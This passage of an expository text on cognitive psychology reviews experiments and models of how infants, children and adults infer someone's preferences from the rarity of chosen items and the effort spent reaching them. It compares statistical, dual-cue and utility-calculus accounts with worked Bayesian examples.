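The group that saw one ball squeezed six times shows that infants weren't just tired of squeaking, or convinced by repetition that squeezing was for blue balls. The best evidence comes from the group that saw the experimenter shake the box. Three blue balls came out of a box of mostly yellow balls, as in the second and third rows, but about twice as many infants squeezed the yellow ball. (A hidden compartment supplied the blue balls.) The evidence that infants respond by degrees is weaker, because the group that saw two balls fell between the others but did not differ significantly from the groups that saw three.

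Across all eight groups, the correlation between L and the average number of squeezes was 0.97. When the model assumed that infants always expect random picking, the correlation was −0.07, so that version can be discarded. When it assumed that infants always expect deliberate picking, the correlation was 0.92, and Gweon and colleagues could not distinguish this version from the one in which infants weigh both possibilities. They suggest that an expectation of deliberate picking might be part of what infants already assume about goal-directed action, which would link the statistical account to the spatial one.

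That uncertainty affects how one should describe the children who watched Squirrel. If children assume that people choose on purpose, they aren't rejecting the idea that Squirrel picked at random. They might still wonder whether he wanted red discs in particular or would have been happy with any toy. If he didn't mind which kind he took, the probability of five red discs would again be p⁵. The arithmetic is the same, but the children would be using it to work out which toys Squirrel wanted, having already assumed that he chose on purpose.

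The experiment with the squeaky balls bears on preference but did not measure it. The infants' squeezing showed whether they expected a yellow ball to squeak, and nobody asked them to choose a ball for the experimenter or to predict which she would take next. An infant could work out that she had picked the squeaky ones without deciding whether she enjoyed the noise. Gweon and colleagues showed that infants can do the part of the reasoning that comes before inferring a preference.

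### Toddlers, and a second try with preschoolers

Kushnir and colleagues had tested preference itself in children not much older. The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others* reports that children aged 18 to 24 months watched an adult take five toys of one kind from a box and play with them happily. That kind made up either 18 or 82 per cent of the box, and the toddlers concluded that she preferred it only when it made up 18 per cent. Five toys picked at random from the other box would all be of the common kind 37 per cent of the time. This comparison is in one respect better than the one with preschoolers, because both boxes held another kind of toy that the adult passed over, so the presence of an alternative cannot by itself explain what the toddlers concluded.

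In 2011, Ma and Xu tested 2-year-olds, comparing random picking, non-random picking and picking with no alternative. Ryerson University's *Informal statistical inference* summarises the study as showing that children of this age infer preferences from such evidence. In 2013, Ma and Xu found that infants too young to talk expect a regular sequence to come from an agent acting on purpose rather than from an inanimate object.

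Researchers, including two from the original team, later repeated the preschool experiment with fifty 3- and 4-year-olds. Children scored 0.88 for the uniform box, 0.63 for the half-and-half box and 1.22 for the 18 per cent box. Only the last score was reliably above chance. The study therefore replicated the effect of a rare kind, but not the increase from the uniform box to the half-and-half box. The slight decrease it found instead means little, because each group had only 16 to 18 children.

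The repetition was a follow-up to a larger experiment in which a single character made the same selection twice, for ten toys in all. In that experiment, the mix in the box had less influence on what children inferred about the character. The statistical account partly predicts this, since drawing ten toys of one kind in a row from a half-and-half box has a probability of only 0.001, low enough to rule out chance even though the toys aren't rare. But ten toys from a box with only one kind of toy are no more informative than five, so children should still have treated that box differently.

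The larger experiment mainly tested how far children extend a preference, the question Kelley had approached through covariation. Children took one character's choice as a sign of that character's own taste. When two characters made the same choice, children expected others of the same kind to share the preference, but they extended it to a different kind of character only if the chosen toys made up 18 per cent of the box.

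A more basic doubt is whether children this young can use proportions at all. In *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?* (2020), 12-month-olds and 3- and 4-year-olds did no better than chance when they had to use the mix in two boxes to judge which of two samples was more likely to contain the object they wanted. The preschoolers were right 71 per cent of the time when the outcome was certain, so the procedure confused some of them but not most. In an earlier experiment, where a machine drew the samples, about 90 per cent of the children got the certain version right, but they still performed at chance when they had to use proportions.

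These children had to predict a random draw, which may be harder than noticing that someone has made an odd choice. The children who watched Squirrel may also have needed only a rough idea, such as "most of the toys were flowers, but he took discs". That would set the 18 per cent box apart from the other two but barely separate those two from each other, which is roughly what happened in the repetition. The same rough idea would be enough to explain the toddlers' results. A better test of whether children use the actual proportion would compare boxes in which the chosen kind made up 5 and 30 per cent, because the chosen kind would be in the minority in both.

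### Does the wording supply the preference?

The psychologists Garvin and Woodward raised a different objection. They argued that children infer a preference because of the experimenter's verbal framing, and that the statistics alone would not lead them to one. For example, asking a child which toy Squirrel likes implies that Squirrel likes something.

The wording of the question can't explain the differences between the groups in the original experiment, because only the contents of the box varied. But it may still have affected how children used the evidence. They might have noticed that five red discs were an unusual selection from a box of flowers, but thought of liking as the reason only when the experimenter mentioned it.

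In most conditions of Gweon and colleagues' infant study, the experimenter said little more than "Look!" as she took out each ball, and she never mentioned liking. The infants still distinguished likely draws from unlikely ones, so noticing the mismatch doesn't seem to depend on talk of preferences. The study doesn't show whether children go on to infer a preference without such talk, because no one tested what the infants thought the experimenter liked.

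Peretz-Lange and Muentener (2021), in *Verbal framing and statistical patterns influence children's attributions*, tested how framing and statistical patterns affect the way 4- and 6-year-olds explain people's behaviour. Both affected how much children attributed behaviour to the situation, but not how much they attributed it to the person. A preference is a personal cause, so the result counts against the view that either influence reliably leads children to infer one. But explaining behaviour is a broader task than picking someone's favourite toy, and the result doesn't overturn the difference that Kushnir and colleagues found.

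### What the proportions leave out

In these experiments the toys came from one box, and the calculation treats them all as equally easy to take. The fruit at a stall might not be. Suppose the single pear is now by the entrance and the nine apples are at the far end, and a woman comes in on five different days and takes the pear each time. Random picking would produce this once in 100,000 tries, so an onlooker who relied on the test would confidently reject chance and conclude that she likes pears.

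The woman may just have taken whatever was closest. Jackson's participants usually took the nearer of two identical balls, so their choices weren't random, but they didn't show a preference for one ball over the other either. Gweon and colleagues recognise that people sometimes pick objects because they are easier to reach, but their model calculates p only from the numbers of pears and apples. If the stallholder moved the pear to the far end of the table, behind all the apples, the woman would have to walk the length of the table for it every day, but the model would still put the probability of her picking five pears by chance at one in 100,000.

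## The single-principle account: both cues follow from rational choice

An onlooker who sees the woman take the only pear on each of five visits should learn more about her tastes if she had to walk the length of the table for it. To make this inference, the onlooker has to consider the walk and the mix of fruit together. In the naive utility calculus, the onlooker does this by assuming that she maximises reward minus cost.

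### From rewards and costs to a plan

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues start with two functions. The reward function R gives the worth of each state of the world, such as having the pear in hand. The cost function C gives the price of each action, such as taking a step. A plan, written π, specifies what the agent will do in every state between her starting point and her goal. Its utility is the total of the rewards she collects minus the costs she pays:

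U(π) = Σ [R(s) − C(π(s))]

Here s stands for each state she passes through, and π(s) is the action she takes there. With the values from the first softmax example and a cost of 1 per step, the direct plan has a utility of 1 for the apple and 2 for the pear. She will turn down any plan with a negative utility, even if the stall has nothing better.

The softmax rule then gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(U(π) / κ). A direct route and a roundabout route to the same pear differ only in cost, so the direct route is more probable because its cost is lower. Efficient movement therefore follows from maximising utility, without a separate rule.

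The teleological stance explains how an agent reaches a goal but takes the goal itself as given. The naive utility calculus also explains her choice of goal, which depends on the same costs. If a stack of crates adds two steps to every route to the pear, the pear's utility drops to 0, and the apple becomes her best option. An observer who knows about the crates will expect her to change her goal as well as her path.

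To reason backwards from her actions, the observer applies Bayes' rule to rewards and costs together, with a likelihood that covers every plan she might have had:

P(actions | C, R) = Σ P(actions | π) × P(π | C, R)

The sum over plans matters when the observer has seen only part of the walk. Two steps along the table fit both a plan to take the pear and a plan to leave by the back door, so the observer adds up the probabilities of all the plans that would begin with those steps.

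### Costs and tastes that differ from person to person

An onlooker often knows neither how much a stranger likes pears nor how hard she finds walking. Suppose that a pear is worth either 1 or 5 more to the woman than an apple, that each step costs her either 0.5 or 2, and that the pear is two steps farther away. With κ at 1, the softmax rule gives these probabilities:

| Her liking for pears | Her walking | Probability that she takes the pear |
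|---|---|---|
| Slight | Easy | 0.50 |
| Slight | Hard | 0.05 |
| Strong | Easy | 0.98 |
| Strong | Hard | 0.73 |

If the onlooker considers all four cases equally likely and then sees her take the pear, the probability that she strongly likes the pear rises from 0.50 to 0.76, and the probability that she finds walking hard falls from 0.50 to 0.34. If the onlooker then notices that she limps, the probability that she strongly likes the pear rises to 0.94, because few people would make that walk on a bad knee for a fruit they only slightly prefer.

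An onlooker can also use her preferences to infer how hard she finds walking. One who knows that she loves pears and sees her settle for an apple should put the probability that she finds walking hard at 0.94. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues also expect people to hesitate most between plans of similar utility, so a woman who keeps turning from one fruit to the other probably finds the two options about equally good.

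In an earlier conference paper, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues built a model that infers costs and rewards jointly, and found that it matched people's inferences better than models that infer only a goal. In *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2025) adopt the idea that each agent has their own utilities and use it to work out whose choices are worth copying. For example, a vegan gains little by ordering what a meat-eater orders, even if the meat-eater knows the menu well.

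### Rarity as a longer walk

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues treat the toy box as a spatial problem by imagining its toys scattered at random, some closer to the agent than others. If Squirrel likes all the toys equally, he should take the closest ones, which will resemble the mix in the box because the toys are placed randomly. If he prefers red discs, he should pass over nearer flowers to reach them, so his selection will contain a larger share of discs than the box does. A child who sees that selection can infer that the discs were worth the extra effort to him.

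A simple row of toys shows how the trouble grows with rarity, although it is only an illustration and not the published model. Put the toys in a long row in random order, one step apart, with Squirrel at the first toy. If red discs make up a share p of the row, the probability that the first disc lies in place k is (1 − p)^(k−1) × p, and its average place is 1/p. Squirrel therefore has to go 1/p − 1 steps farther, on average, than he would for any toy at all:

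| Share of red discs | Average place of the first disc | Extra steps for one disc | Extra steps for five discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 18% | 5.6 | 4.6 | 23 |

If each step lowers Squirrel's utility by one unit and he always maximises utility, he will take 4.6 extra steps to get a disc only if it is worth at least 4.6 units more to him than a flower. The child learns nothing from the uniform row about whether he prefers discs to flowers. The child can infer a stronger preference when discs are rarer, for the same reason that a longer walk to the pear implied a stronger liking.

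Rarity matters here only because rare toys tend to be farther away. An observer who can see where the disc lies should use its actual distance instead of its rarity. If the only disc is first in the row, taking it requires no extra effort, so the choice gives no evidence about Squirrel's tastes.

### Rarity without a longer walk

Rarity can also matter when all the toys are equally easy to take, provided that Squirrel's choices are noisy. Suppose he likes red discs enough to be four times as likely to take any given disc as any given flower. Under the softmax rule with κ at 1, this means that a disc is worth about 1.4 units more to him, since exp(1.4) is roughly 4. In a large box with a share p of discs, he takes a disc with probability

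4p / (4p + 1 − p)

An indifferent Squirrel takes a disc with probability p, the proportion of discs in the box. When discs make up 18 per cent of the box, a Squirrel that prefers discs takes one with probability 0.47 and an indifferent Squirrel does so with probability 0.18, so each disc taken multiplies the odds of preference over indifference by about 2.6. Five discs multiply the odds by 118, calculated from unrounded figures. In the half-and-half box, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.50, and five discs multiply the odds by only 10.5. In the uniform box, both probabilities are 1, so the odds don't change.

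A stronger liking changes the figures. The table adds a Squirrel who is 20 times as likely to take any given disc as any given flower, and the last column compares him with the one who has a milder liking:

| Share of red discs | Mild liking against indifference | Strong liking against indifference | Strong against mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 50% | 10.5 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
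| 18% | 118 to 1 | 1,900 to 1 | 16 to 1 |

Five discs from a box of mostly flowers are thus better evidence that Squirrel likes discs, and that he likes them a lot. If he liked them only mildly, he would probably have taken a flower or two, because the box held so many. With the same mild liking, he could more easily have taken five discs in a row from the half-and-half box.

If Squirrel had no costs and made no errors, he would always take a red disc, however mild his preference, and every ratio in the last column would be 1 to 1. An observer could then infer from rarity that he had a preference, but not how strong it was. An account therefore needs costs or errors to explain why uncommon choices reveal stronger preferences.

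### A model from economics

*A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2008) applied the noisy-choice version to the children who watched Squirrel. It used the mixed multinomial logit, which combines the softmax rule with a range of possible tastes. Economists have fitted this model to people's choices of cars, telephone services and refrigerators.

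The model draws a utility for each kind of toy from a bell curve centred on zero, so it favours no kind at the start and makes mild likes and dislikes more probable than extreme ones. It treats each of the 38 toys in the box as a separate option and uses the softmax rule to calculate how probable Squirrel's five choices would be under a given set of utilities. The researchers drew a million sets of utilities at random and weighted each by that probability. They then assumed that a child offered a disc, a flower and a cylinder would choose as Squirrel would, and averaged the predicted choices over the weighted sets.

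The predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.93. The model has essentially one adjustable number, the width of the bell curve, and changing it made little difference once the variance was above 1.

The clearest mismatch involved the uniform box. The model picks each of the three toys equally often because this box provides no information about preferences, whereas the children leaned slightly towards discs. Lucas and colleagues suggested that the children might have thought of options outside the box, and adding one unseen option to the model raised the correlation to 0.95. In their 2014 paper, they explained that Squirrel could have declined to take anything, so taking a disc was a sign of liking it. If so, the children's leaning towards discs should disappear when Squirrel has to take something. However, that leaning was not statistically significant, so there may be nothing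 to explain.

A high correlation is a weak test when there are only three boxes to predict, because any model that gives more weight to rarer choices would put them in the right order. The model also fits the later repetition of the experiment, in which children did no better with the half-and-half box than with the uniform one, less well than it fits the original scores. But the choice rule does make some difference. Lucas and colleagues also tried elimination by aspects, in which a chooser repeatedly picks a desirable feature and discards every option that lacks it. A simple version could not reproduce many of the basic findings, and an elaborate one still fitted worse than the logit.

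Lucas and colleagues do not claim that children carry out these calculations. They accept that children might instead be checking whether the choices were random, as Kushnir and colleagues proposed. But they think the two explanations can be distinguished, because only the logit model also estimates how strong a preference is.

Hu and colleagues tested this in an experiment reported in the 2014 paper. A puppet chose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The puppet never chose between A and B, yet 86 per cent of the 31 preschoolers inferred that it preferred A. The children can't simply have counted choices, because the puppet had chosen B more often. When each toy was compared with a new one, 82 per cent thought the puppet would like A better than the new toy, 57 per cent thought so for B, and 36 per cent for C.

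The logit predicts this result, since the puppet's lapses from B to C suggest that it values the two almost equally. But the result doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, because a child who only checked for random choice would also be surer about A. A puppet choosing at random would take A five times out of five with a probability of 0.03, and B at least seven times out of ten with a probability of 0.17. A sharper test would have the puppet take B 28 times out of 40, which is still 70 per cent of the time. A puppet choosing at random would take B at least that often with a probability of only 0.008, so a child who only checked for random choice would now be surer about B, while the logit would still predict more confidence about A.

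### What does a toy within reach cost?

The toy-box experiments are the hardest case for a principle of efficiency, because Squirrel doesn't have to go anywhere. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues answer that costs include time and attention as well as effort. If Squirrel had to inspect toys one by one until he found a disc, he would look at 5.6 of them on average in the 18 per cent box. Each look would add to the cost of getting a disc, as each step does when he walks along the row.

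Still, Squirrel would hardly need to search that way, because he looked into the box before he picked, and a red disc among blue flowers is easy to spot. The extra effort may be close to nothing. An observer who expects perfect efficiency could infer from even trivial extra effort that Squirrel wasn't indifferent, since an indifferent agent would never make it. But the observer could infer only that he preferred the disc enough to spend an extra glance or two finding it.

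When choices are noisy, a trivial extra cost is weak evidence even of that. Suppose κ is 1 and a disc costs Squirrel 0.1 more to take than a flower. If he likes both equally, he is 0.90 times (exp(−0.1)) as likely to take a given disc as a given flower. The extra cost barely changes what a child could infer, and nearly all the evidence comes from the number of flowers he passed over.

The noise, though, may consist of small differences in effort that the child cannot see. One toy lies closest to Squirrel's paw, another is at an awkward angle, and a third is where he is already looking. Even if he takes all this into account and always picks the best toy, his choices can look like softmax choices to a child who doesn't see these differences. About 31 of the 38 toys in the 18 per cent box are flowers and only seven are discs, so an indifferent Squirrel who took the handiest toy would usually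 take a flower.

On this reading, the noisy-choice calculation is also about efficiency, so the number of flowers should matter little when Squirrel doesn't have to search. An experimenter could test this by sorting the toys into two open trays, one of discs and one of flowers, at the same distance from him. All the toys in a tray would be about equally easy to reach, so 31 flowers would give him little more reason to choose that tray than seven would. An observer who reasoned about effort should then draw nearly the same conclusion from his choice of five discs, however many flowers there were. If children still treated the discs as stronger evidence of a preference when flowers outnumbered them, they would be counting toys, as the econometric model does, and hidden effort would not explain their inference.

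### Efficiency or rational choice in general

In 2018, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues based the single-principle account on efficiency alone. The earlier conference version, *The Naïve Utility Calculus unifies spatial and statistical routes to preference*, bases it on the assumption that agents maximise utilities. These assumptions differ if efficiency means only reaching a goal at the lowest cost. In that sense, the woman at the stall would be equally efficient walking straight to the pear or straight to an apple. An onlooker can infer what she prefers only by assuming that she also weighs rewards against costs when choosing a fruit. Even the spatial inference therefore depends on assuming that she maximises utility.

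The noise makes the matter less clear because it can represent at least three things. If it represents hidden costs, the explanation still rests on efficiency. If it represents hidden tastes, such as a fondness for one particularly shiny disc, the person is still maximising utility, but the noise has nothing to do with effort. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues attribute the noise to inexact estimates of utility, which makes it a limit on rationality. All three produce the same pattern of choices if the hidden costs or tastes follow the right distribution, so a good fit to judgments can't show which one people have in mind.

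In *Beyond rationality*, Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger loosen the idea of efficiency in another way. They note that people often move inefficiently because of mood or habit, and propose that observers judge each person's efficiency against that person's own baseline.

In *Learning Structured Preferences*, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum had already described the wider principle that people act to satisfy their preferences, which they call the principle of rationality. They describe both the inverse planning of Baker and colleagues and the econometric model of Lucas and colleagues as ways of inverting this principle to infer preferences from choices. Their own experiment, with 480 adults, involved no movement. Participants read, for instance, that a man had chosen a holiday with three days on the beach and four on a cruise over one with four days on the beach and two on a cruise. They then predicted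 which of two new packages he should take.

Some goods in the experiment were useful only together, like bicycle wheels and a frame, and others could replace one another, like two brands of cherry soda. Participants drew different conclusions from the same numbers in these two cases, and an observer who tracked only effort or rarity would have no reason to do that. But simple rules of thumb matched their answers about as well as the utility model did, so the results are weak evidence that people calculate utilities.

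The trial runs for that experiment better support a role for cost. Participants inferred a package's price from its size, although nobody had mentioned prices, so the researchers had to add a statement that both packages cost the same. People may therefore assume costs that an experimenter doesn't mention, and the children who watched Squirrel might have done so too.

Jern and colleagues present their model of choices between bags of candy as an instance of the naive utility calculus, though no bag takes a longer walk or a harder reach than another. They also apply the model to choices involving electric shocks, where every option is unpleasant and the chooser picks the least bad. Efficiency in the strict sense would explain little about such choices, because each option takes the same effort to select.

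The single principle is therefore rational choice, and efficient movement is one of its consequences. The price of this breadth is that the principle predicts nothing until the researcher decides what the options are, what each is worth, what each costs and how noisy the choice is. The woman's five visits to the stall show how much depends on these decisions. As before, let a pear be worth 5 to a pear-lover and 2 to someone indifferent, let an apple be worth 2 to both, and let the short walk cost 1 and the long one 3. With κ at 1, five pears multiply the odds that she is a pear-lover by the following amounts:

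| Where the fruit lies | Each fruit is a separate option | She decides between "apple" and "pear" first |
|---|---|---|
| Pear by the entrance, nine apples at the far end | 40 | 1.8 |
| Nine apples by the entrance, pear at the far end | 940,000 | 8,700 |

Whatever the chooser decides, the observer learns far more when the pear is at the far end. The test for random picking could not reproduce this difference. But the size of the difference depends heavily on what counts as an option. A researcher who could define the options after seeing people's judgments could fit many patterns, so explaining the effect of distance alone or rarity alone does not strongly support the principle.

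A better test is how the two cues combine. In a single visit where each fruit is a separate option, taking a faraway pear over one nearby apple multiplies the odds that she is a pear-lover by 6.1. If there are nine apples and one pear, all equally close, taking the pear multiplies the odds by 6.9. An observer who made these judgments separately and multiplied them would get 42 for a pear that is both rare and far away. A single calculation that includes both cues gives 15.7. It could never give more than about 20, because valuing a pear 3 units more makes someone at most exp(3), or about 20, times as likely to take it. Multiplying the separate judgments counts the same liking twice. The observer could correct for this by giving each cue less weight, but would then learn too little from a pear that was only rare or only far away.

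## Do adults' judgments fit one principle or two cues?

All three accounts predict that an onlooker will infer that the woman likes pears if she takes one that is both rare and far away, and will learn almost nothing if she takes a common pear from the near end of the table, so neither case shows which account is right. The accounts make different predictions when the rare fruit is also the nearest, and when the woman passes a rare fruit by the entrance to fetch a common one from the far end.

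### Four ways to lay out a fruit stall

Suppose the stall has ten pieces of fruit, nine of one kind and one of the other, with pears at one end of the table and apples at the other. The woman takes a pear. As before, a pear is worth 5 to a pear-lover and 2 to someone indifferent, and an apple is worth 2 to both. The short walk still subtracts 1, the long one subtracts 3, and κ is still 1.

The table shows how much her choice multiplies the odds that she is a pear-lover, for three observers. The "distance only" observer notices how far away each kind of fruit is but not how many there are. The "rarity only" observer counts the fruit but ignores the distances. The "single calculation" observer uses both, treating each piece of fruit as a separate option.

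| The pear she takes | Distance only | Rarity only | Single calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and far | 6.1 | 6.9 | 15.7 |
| Rare and near | 1.1 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| Common and far | 6.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Common and near | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

In the two middle rows, the observers who each use a single cue disagree, while the single calculation gives only weak evidence of a preference. In one row, an indifferent woman would take the rare pear by the entrance 45 per cent of the time, because all the apples are a long walk away. In the other, she would take one of the nine distant pears 55 per cent of the time, because pears outnumber apples nine to one.

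A dual-system observer judges distance and rarity separately and then combines the results. If she multiplies them, she gets 42, 7.8, 6.8 and 1.2, in the order of the table, all higher than the single calculation gives. She can give each judgment less weight by raising it to a power below 1. The powers that bring her closest to the single calculation, on a logarithmic scale, are 0.56 for distance and 0.62 for rarity, which give 9.0, 3.5, 2.9 and 1.1.

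No choice of weights would remove the remaining error, because fixed weights make distance strengthen the evidence by the same factor for rare and common pears, here 2.6. In the single calculation, a rare pear is 7.5 times as strong evidence when it is far away as when it is near, while a common pear is only 1.7 times as strong.

A longer table would make the difference easier to see. If the effort of the long walk were 5 instead of 3, the factor for the rare pear by the entrance would fall to 1.2 in the single calculation. As the walk grew longer, the choice would eventually stop being evidence of a preference, since nearly everyone would take the only fruit within easy reach. The dual-system observer's factor would never fall below 3.3, because she judges rarity without considering distance.

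These predictions assume that each fruit is a separate option. If the woman instead decides between "apple" and "pear" first, the single calculation gives the same figures as the distance-only column, so here too researchers have to define the options in advance.

### Tests that combined the cues

Two studies have compared the accounts directly. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus unifies spatial and statistical routes to preference*, adults inferred an agent's preferences from a combination of spatial and statistical information. A model in which the agent maximises utility predicted their answers more accurately than plausible alternatives.

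Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2018) compared a model of the efficiency principle with dual-system models. The efficiency model best predicted how sensitive people were to spatial and statistical information, even when the researchers fitted the dual-system models to the participants' judgments.

Fitting gives a model an advantage because researchers choose the weights after seeing the answers, much as the weights of 0.56 and 0.62 brought the dual-system observer closer to the single calculation. If the efficiency model still did better, badly chosen weights were probably not the dual-system models' only problem. This makes the result more persuasive than a high correlation for the efficiency model alone.

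Still, a dual-system model needs a theory of how people judge distance, a theory of how they judge rarity, and a rule for combining the two. If either theory were poor, the whole model would do badly, even if people did judge the cues separately. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the particular dual-system models the researchers built than against the idea of two abilities.

The choice of scenes also matters. If the rare items were mostly far away and the common ones mostly near, all the models would make similar predictions, and small differences would decide between them. Scenes like those in the middle rows of the table provide most of the evidence for telling the models apart. The researchers limit their conclusion to adults, which leaves open whether children begin with one ability or two.

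### Forty-seven choices without a walk

If a single principle explains both cues, it should also explain choices that involve no movement. Jern and colleagues tested this with a much larger set of choices than earlier studies had used. They gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing some bags of candy and the one a person had picked. The chosen bag always contained a particular candy, X. The students ranked the cards from weakest to strongest evidence that the person liked X, with ties allowed.

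About half the students saw electric shocks to different parts of the body instead of candies, and judged how well the person tolerated shock X. The cards covered every distinct choice with up to five candies or shocks, subject to a few restrictions such as no two identical bags, so the researchers could not pick only the cases that suited their model.

The model sets a bag's value to the sum of the values of its contents, then applies softmax and Bayes' rule to the chosen bag. The researchers ranked the cards by either the expected value of X given the choice or the probability that X was the person's favourite. They also tried two rankings that each used only part of Bayes' rule. One used the likelihood, which is how probable the choice would be if X were the favourite. The other used surprise, which is how improbable the choice was when averaged over all the tastes a person might have.

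In a small example from the paper, each candy is worth 1 or 2, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so X has an expected value of 1.40 before anyone chooses:

| What the person takes | Expected value of X | Likelihood if X is the favourite | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and A, over X and B | 1.40 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| X and A, over B | 1.45 | 0.82 | 1.3 |
| X, over A | 1.51 | 0.59 | 2.0 |
| X, over A or B in separate bags | 1.56 | 0.42 | 3.0 |

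In the top row, both bags contain X, so the choice gives no information about how much the person likes it, and the expected value stays at 1.40. Yet the choice is as surprising as taking X over A, which does give information. In the last two rows, likelihood wrongly ranks picking X over one rival as better evidence than picking it over two, because a person with two rivals to consider is less likely to pick any given bag, including her favourite.

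Jern and colleagues compared each ranking with the students' average ranking, after excluding five students whose answers were far from the rest:

| What the model ranks choices by | Correlation for candy | Correlation for shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of X | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Probability that X is the favourite, or the best tolerated | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Likelihood alone | −0.51 | −0.28 |
| Surprise alone | 0.74 | 0.59 |

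The researchers connect the surprise model with the idea that children notice violations of random sampling, but the model is not quite a fair test of the statistical account. On one card, the person chose among four bags that all contained X. The surprise model counts this choice as evidence of a preference because any particular bag has a one-in-four chance of being picked at random. The calculation for Squirrel would instead use the probability that a random pick yields X, which is 1 here, so it would correctly give no evidence of a preference.

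That calculation mispredicts other judgments, though. In three of the choices, a person takes four candies including X over one other candy, takes X over one other candy, or takes X over a bag of four others. A random pick between the two bags would yield X half the time in each case, so all three choices should be equally good evidence that the person prefers X. In the participants' average ranking, from weakest evidence to strongest, they came 14th, 34th and 47th. Participants evidently considered what the person got and gave up as well as how often chance would have produced X. A defender of the statistical account could reply that it was never meant for bags of mixed candy, but then people would need another ability to judge those choices.

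The model's success does not depend on softmax. For candy, the correlation was 0.97 when the researchers assumed that hidden influences on choice follow a normal distribution, and 0.96 when they made the probability of a choice proportional to its value. For shocks, the normal distribution did as well as softmax, at 0.90, but the correlation fell to 0.71 with the proportional rule. A model of perfect maximisers would also have ranked the 47 choices in nearly the same way, so the researchers needed a separate experiment to show that people expect some noise.

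The model made one consistent mistake with candy. Five cards showed only one bag, and on another eight X was in every bag. None of these 13 cards reveals how much the person likes X, so the model ranked them equally. Participants ranked the one-bag cards lower than the other eight, perhaps because the person obviously hadn't made a choice.

### Could a checklist do the same?

Someone could also rank the cards using a checklist of features, such as the number of candies in the chosen bag, the number of bags the person passed over, and whether X appeared in any other bag, without thinking about what the person valued. Jern and colleagues drew up ten such features and fitted a weight for each to the average rankings. The fitted weights gave the features the same advantage over the utility model, which had none, that the dual-system models had in 2018. Even so, all ten features together could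 not beat the utility model for candy, though two were enough to beat it for shocks.

A checklist with many weights can fit the quirks of the cards it was trained on. To guard against this, the researchers ran 500 rounds in which they trained the checklist on 37 cards, used five more to choose the best features, and tested it on the remaining five. On the test cards, the checklist's average correlation was 0.77 for candy and 0.69 for shocks, compared with 0.98 and 0.90 for the utility model. A version of the checklist penalised for using more features and larger weights reached 0.85 and 0.88, so the utility model has a clear advantage for candy but almost none for shocks.

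The differences between individuals are larger. In the candy group, most people's rankings required at least four features to match the utility model, and for 13 of the 41 people the full checklist never beat it. In the shock group, a single feature described 21 of the 39 people better than the utility model did, and each of five features was the best one for at least one person. Many people in the shock group may have been using simple rules, even though their average ranking looks much like the result of reasoning about utility.

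Jern and colleagues suggest that people may reason differently about unpleasant options, as they do when making their own choices. The shock task may also just have been harder. People agreed less about shocks, with individual rankings correlating with the group average at 0.76, compared with 0.90 for candy. Either way, the single principle explains judgments about attractive options better than judgments about unpleasant ones.

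### When two rules conflict

The psychologist Newtson showed a further weakness of checklists in 1974. He described two people who each chose to babysit for a professor instead of going to the beach or filling in for a friend at the library. The details of the options varied, and in one version, one person could also study while babysitting and the other had no reason to babysit except to please the professor. Participants judged which person was more ingratiating.

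Newtson's participants thought that a choice revealed more about a motive when the chosen option had fewer other attractions and when the rejected options had more. These two rules conflicted when one person chose an option with more attractions but also gave up more attractions. Attribution theorists did not resolve this conflict.

Jern and colleagues repeated the experiment online with candy. Each of 160 people compared one of eight pairs of choices. In the conflict pair, one person took a bag with only X, passing up two bags with one candy each. The other took a bag with X and another candy, passing up two bags with two candies each. With candies worth 1 or 2 as above, the model's probability that X is worth 2 is 0.556 for the person who took only X and 0.545 for the other. Participants on average also judged that the person who took only X had the stronger preference for it (p = 0.010),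 and their judgments matched the model's for the other seven pairs.

The gap in this example is tiny, so the agreement is impressive for the gap's direction but not its size. The experiment could not test sizes, and none of the 28 comparisons between pairs was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues say that Jern and colleagues validated, with adults and in more complex settings, the economic model that Lucas and colleagues had applied to children. This is fair for choices among listed options. But in Jern and colleagues' experiments no bag was farther away than another, so they cannot show how people combine rarity with distance. They support the broader claim that people use a theory of choice to reason backwards from what someone chose to what they prefer.

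### When there are too many plans to consider

To reason backwards exactly, the observer must consider everything the agent might have done. That is easy with two fruits and a straight table. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018) tested what happens when there are many ways to reach the same goal.

Nakahashi and Yamada begin with a robot that has to pass through an orange door or a green one. Each door needs a key of the same colour, which the robot must assemble from three parts scattered around a room. Suppose it has collected parts that could belong to either key, and the rest of an orange key lies close by. An ideal observer would notice that the robot passed up a shorter route to an orange key and conclude that it wants the green door. Nakahashi and Yamada point out that people often guess the orange door instead, because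 they overlook the shorter route.

Full inverse planning adds up the probabilities of all the plans that lead to a goal:

P(moves | goal) ∝ Σ P(moves | plan) × P(plan | goal)

Here P(moves | plan) is the probability of the observed moves if the agent had that plan from the start. Nakahashi and Yamada replace it with P(plan | moves), the probability that an observer would predict the plan after seeing the moves:

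P(moves | goal) ∝ Σ P(plan | moves) × P(plan | goal)

In their model, a plan is easier to predict if the agent can finish it with little effort from where it is now. The model therefore gives more weight to the obvious ways of finishing than to the routes the agent could have taken earlier. The researchers call this a bias towards predictable plans. Observers who can't consider every plan may judge agents as if they chose a plan to suit the moves they had already made, although agents don't choose plans that way.

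In a test of the model, 47 adults in Japan watched an agent collect coloured shapes in a fixed order to build an item. In each of nine tasks, they saw part of the agent's path and rated how likely the agent was to be making each of four items. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.916 with the model with the bias and 0.765 with full inverse planning. The difference was also significant when the researchers compared the models person by person (p = 0.03).

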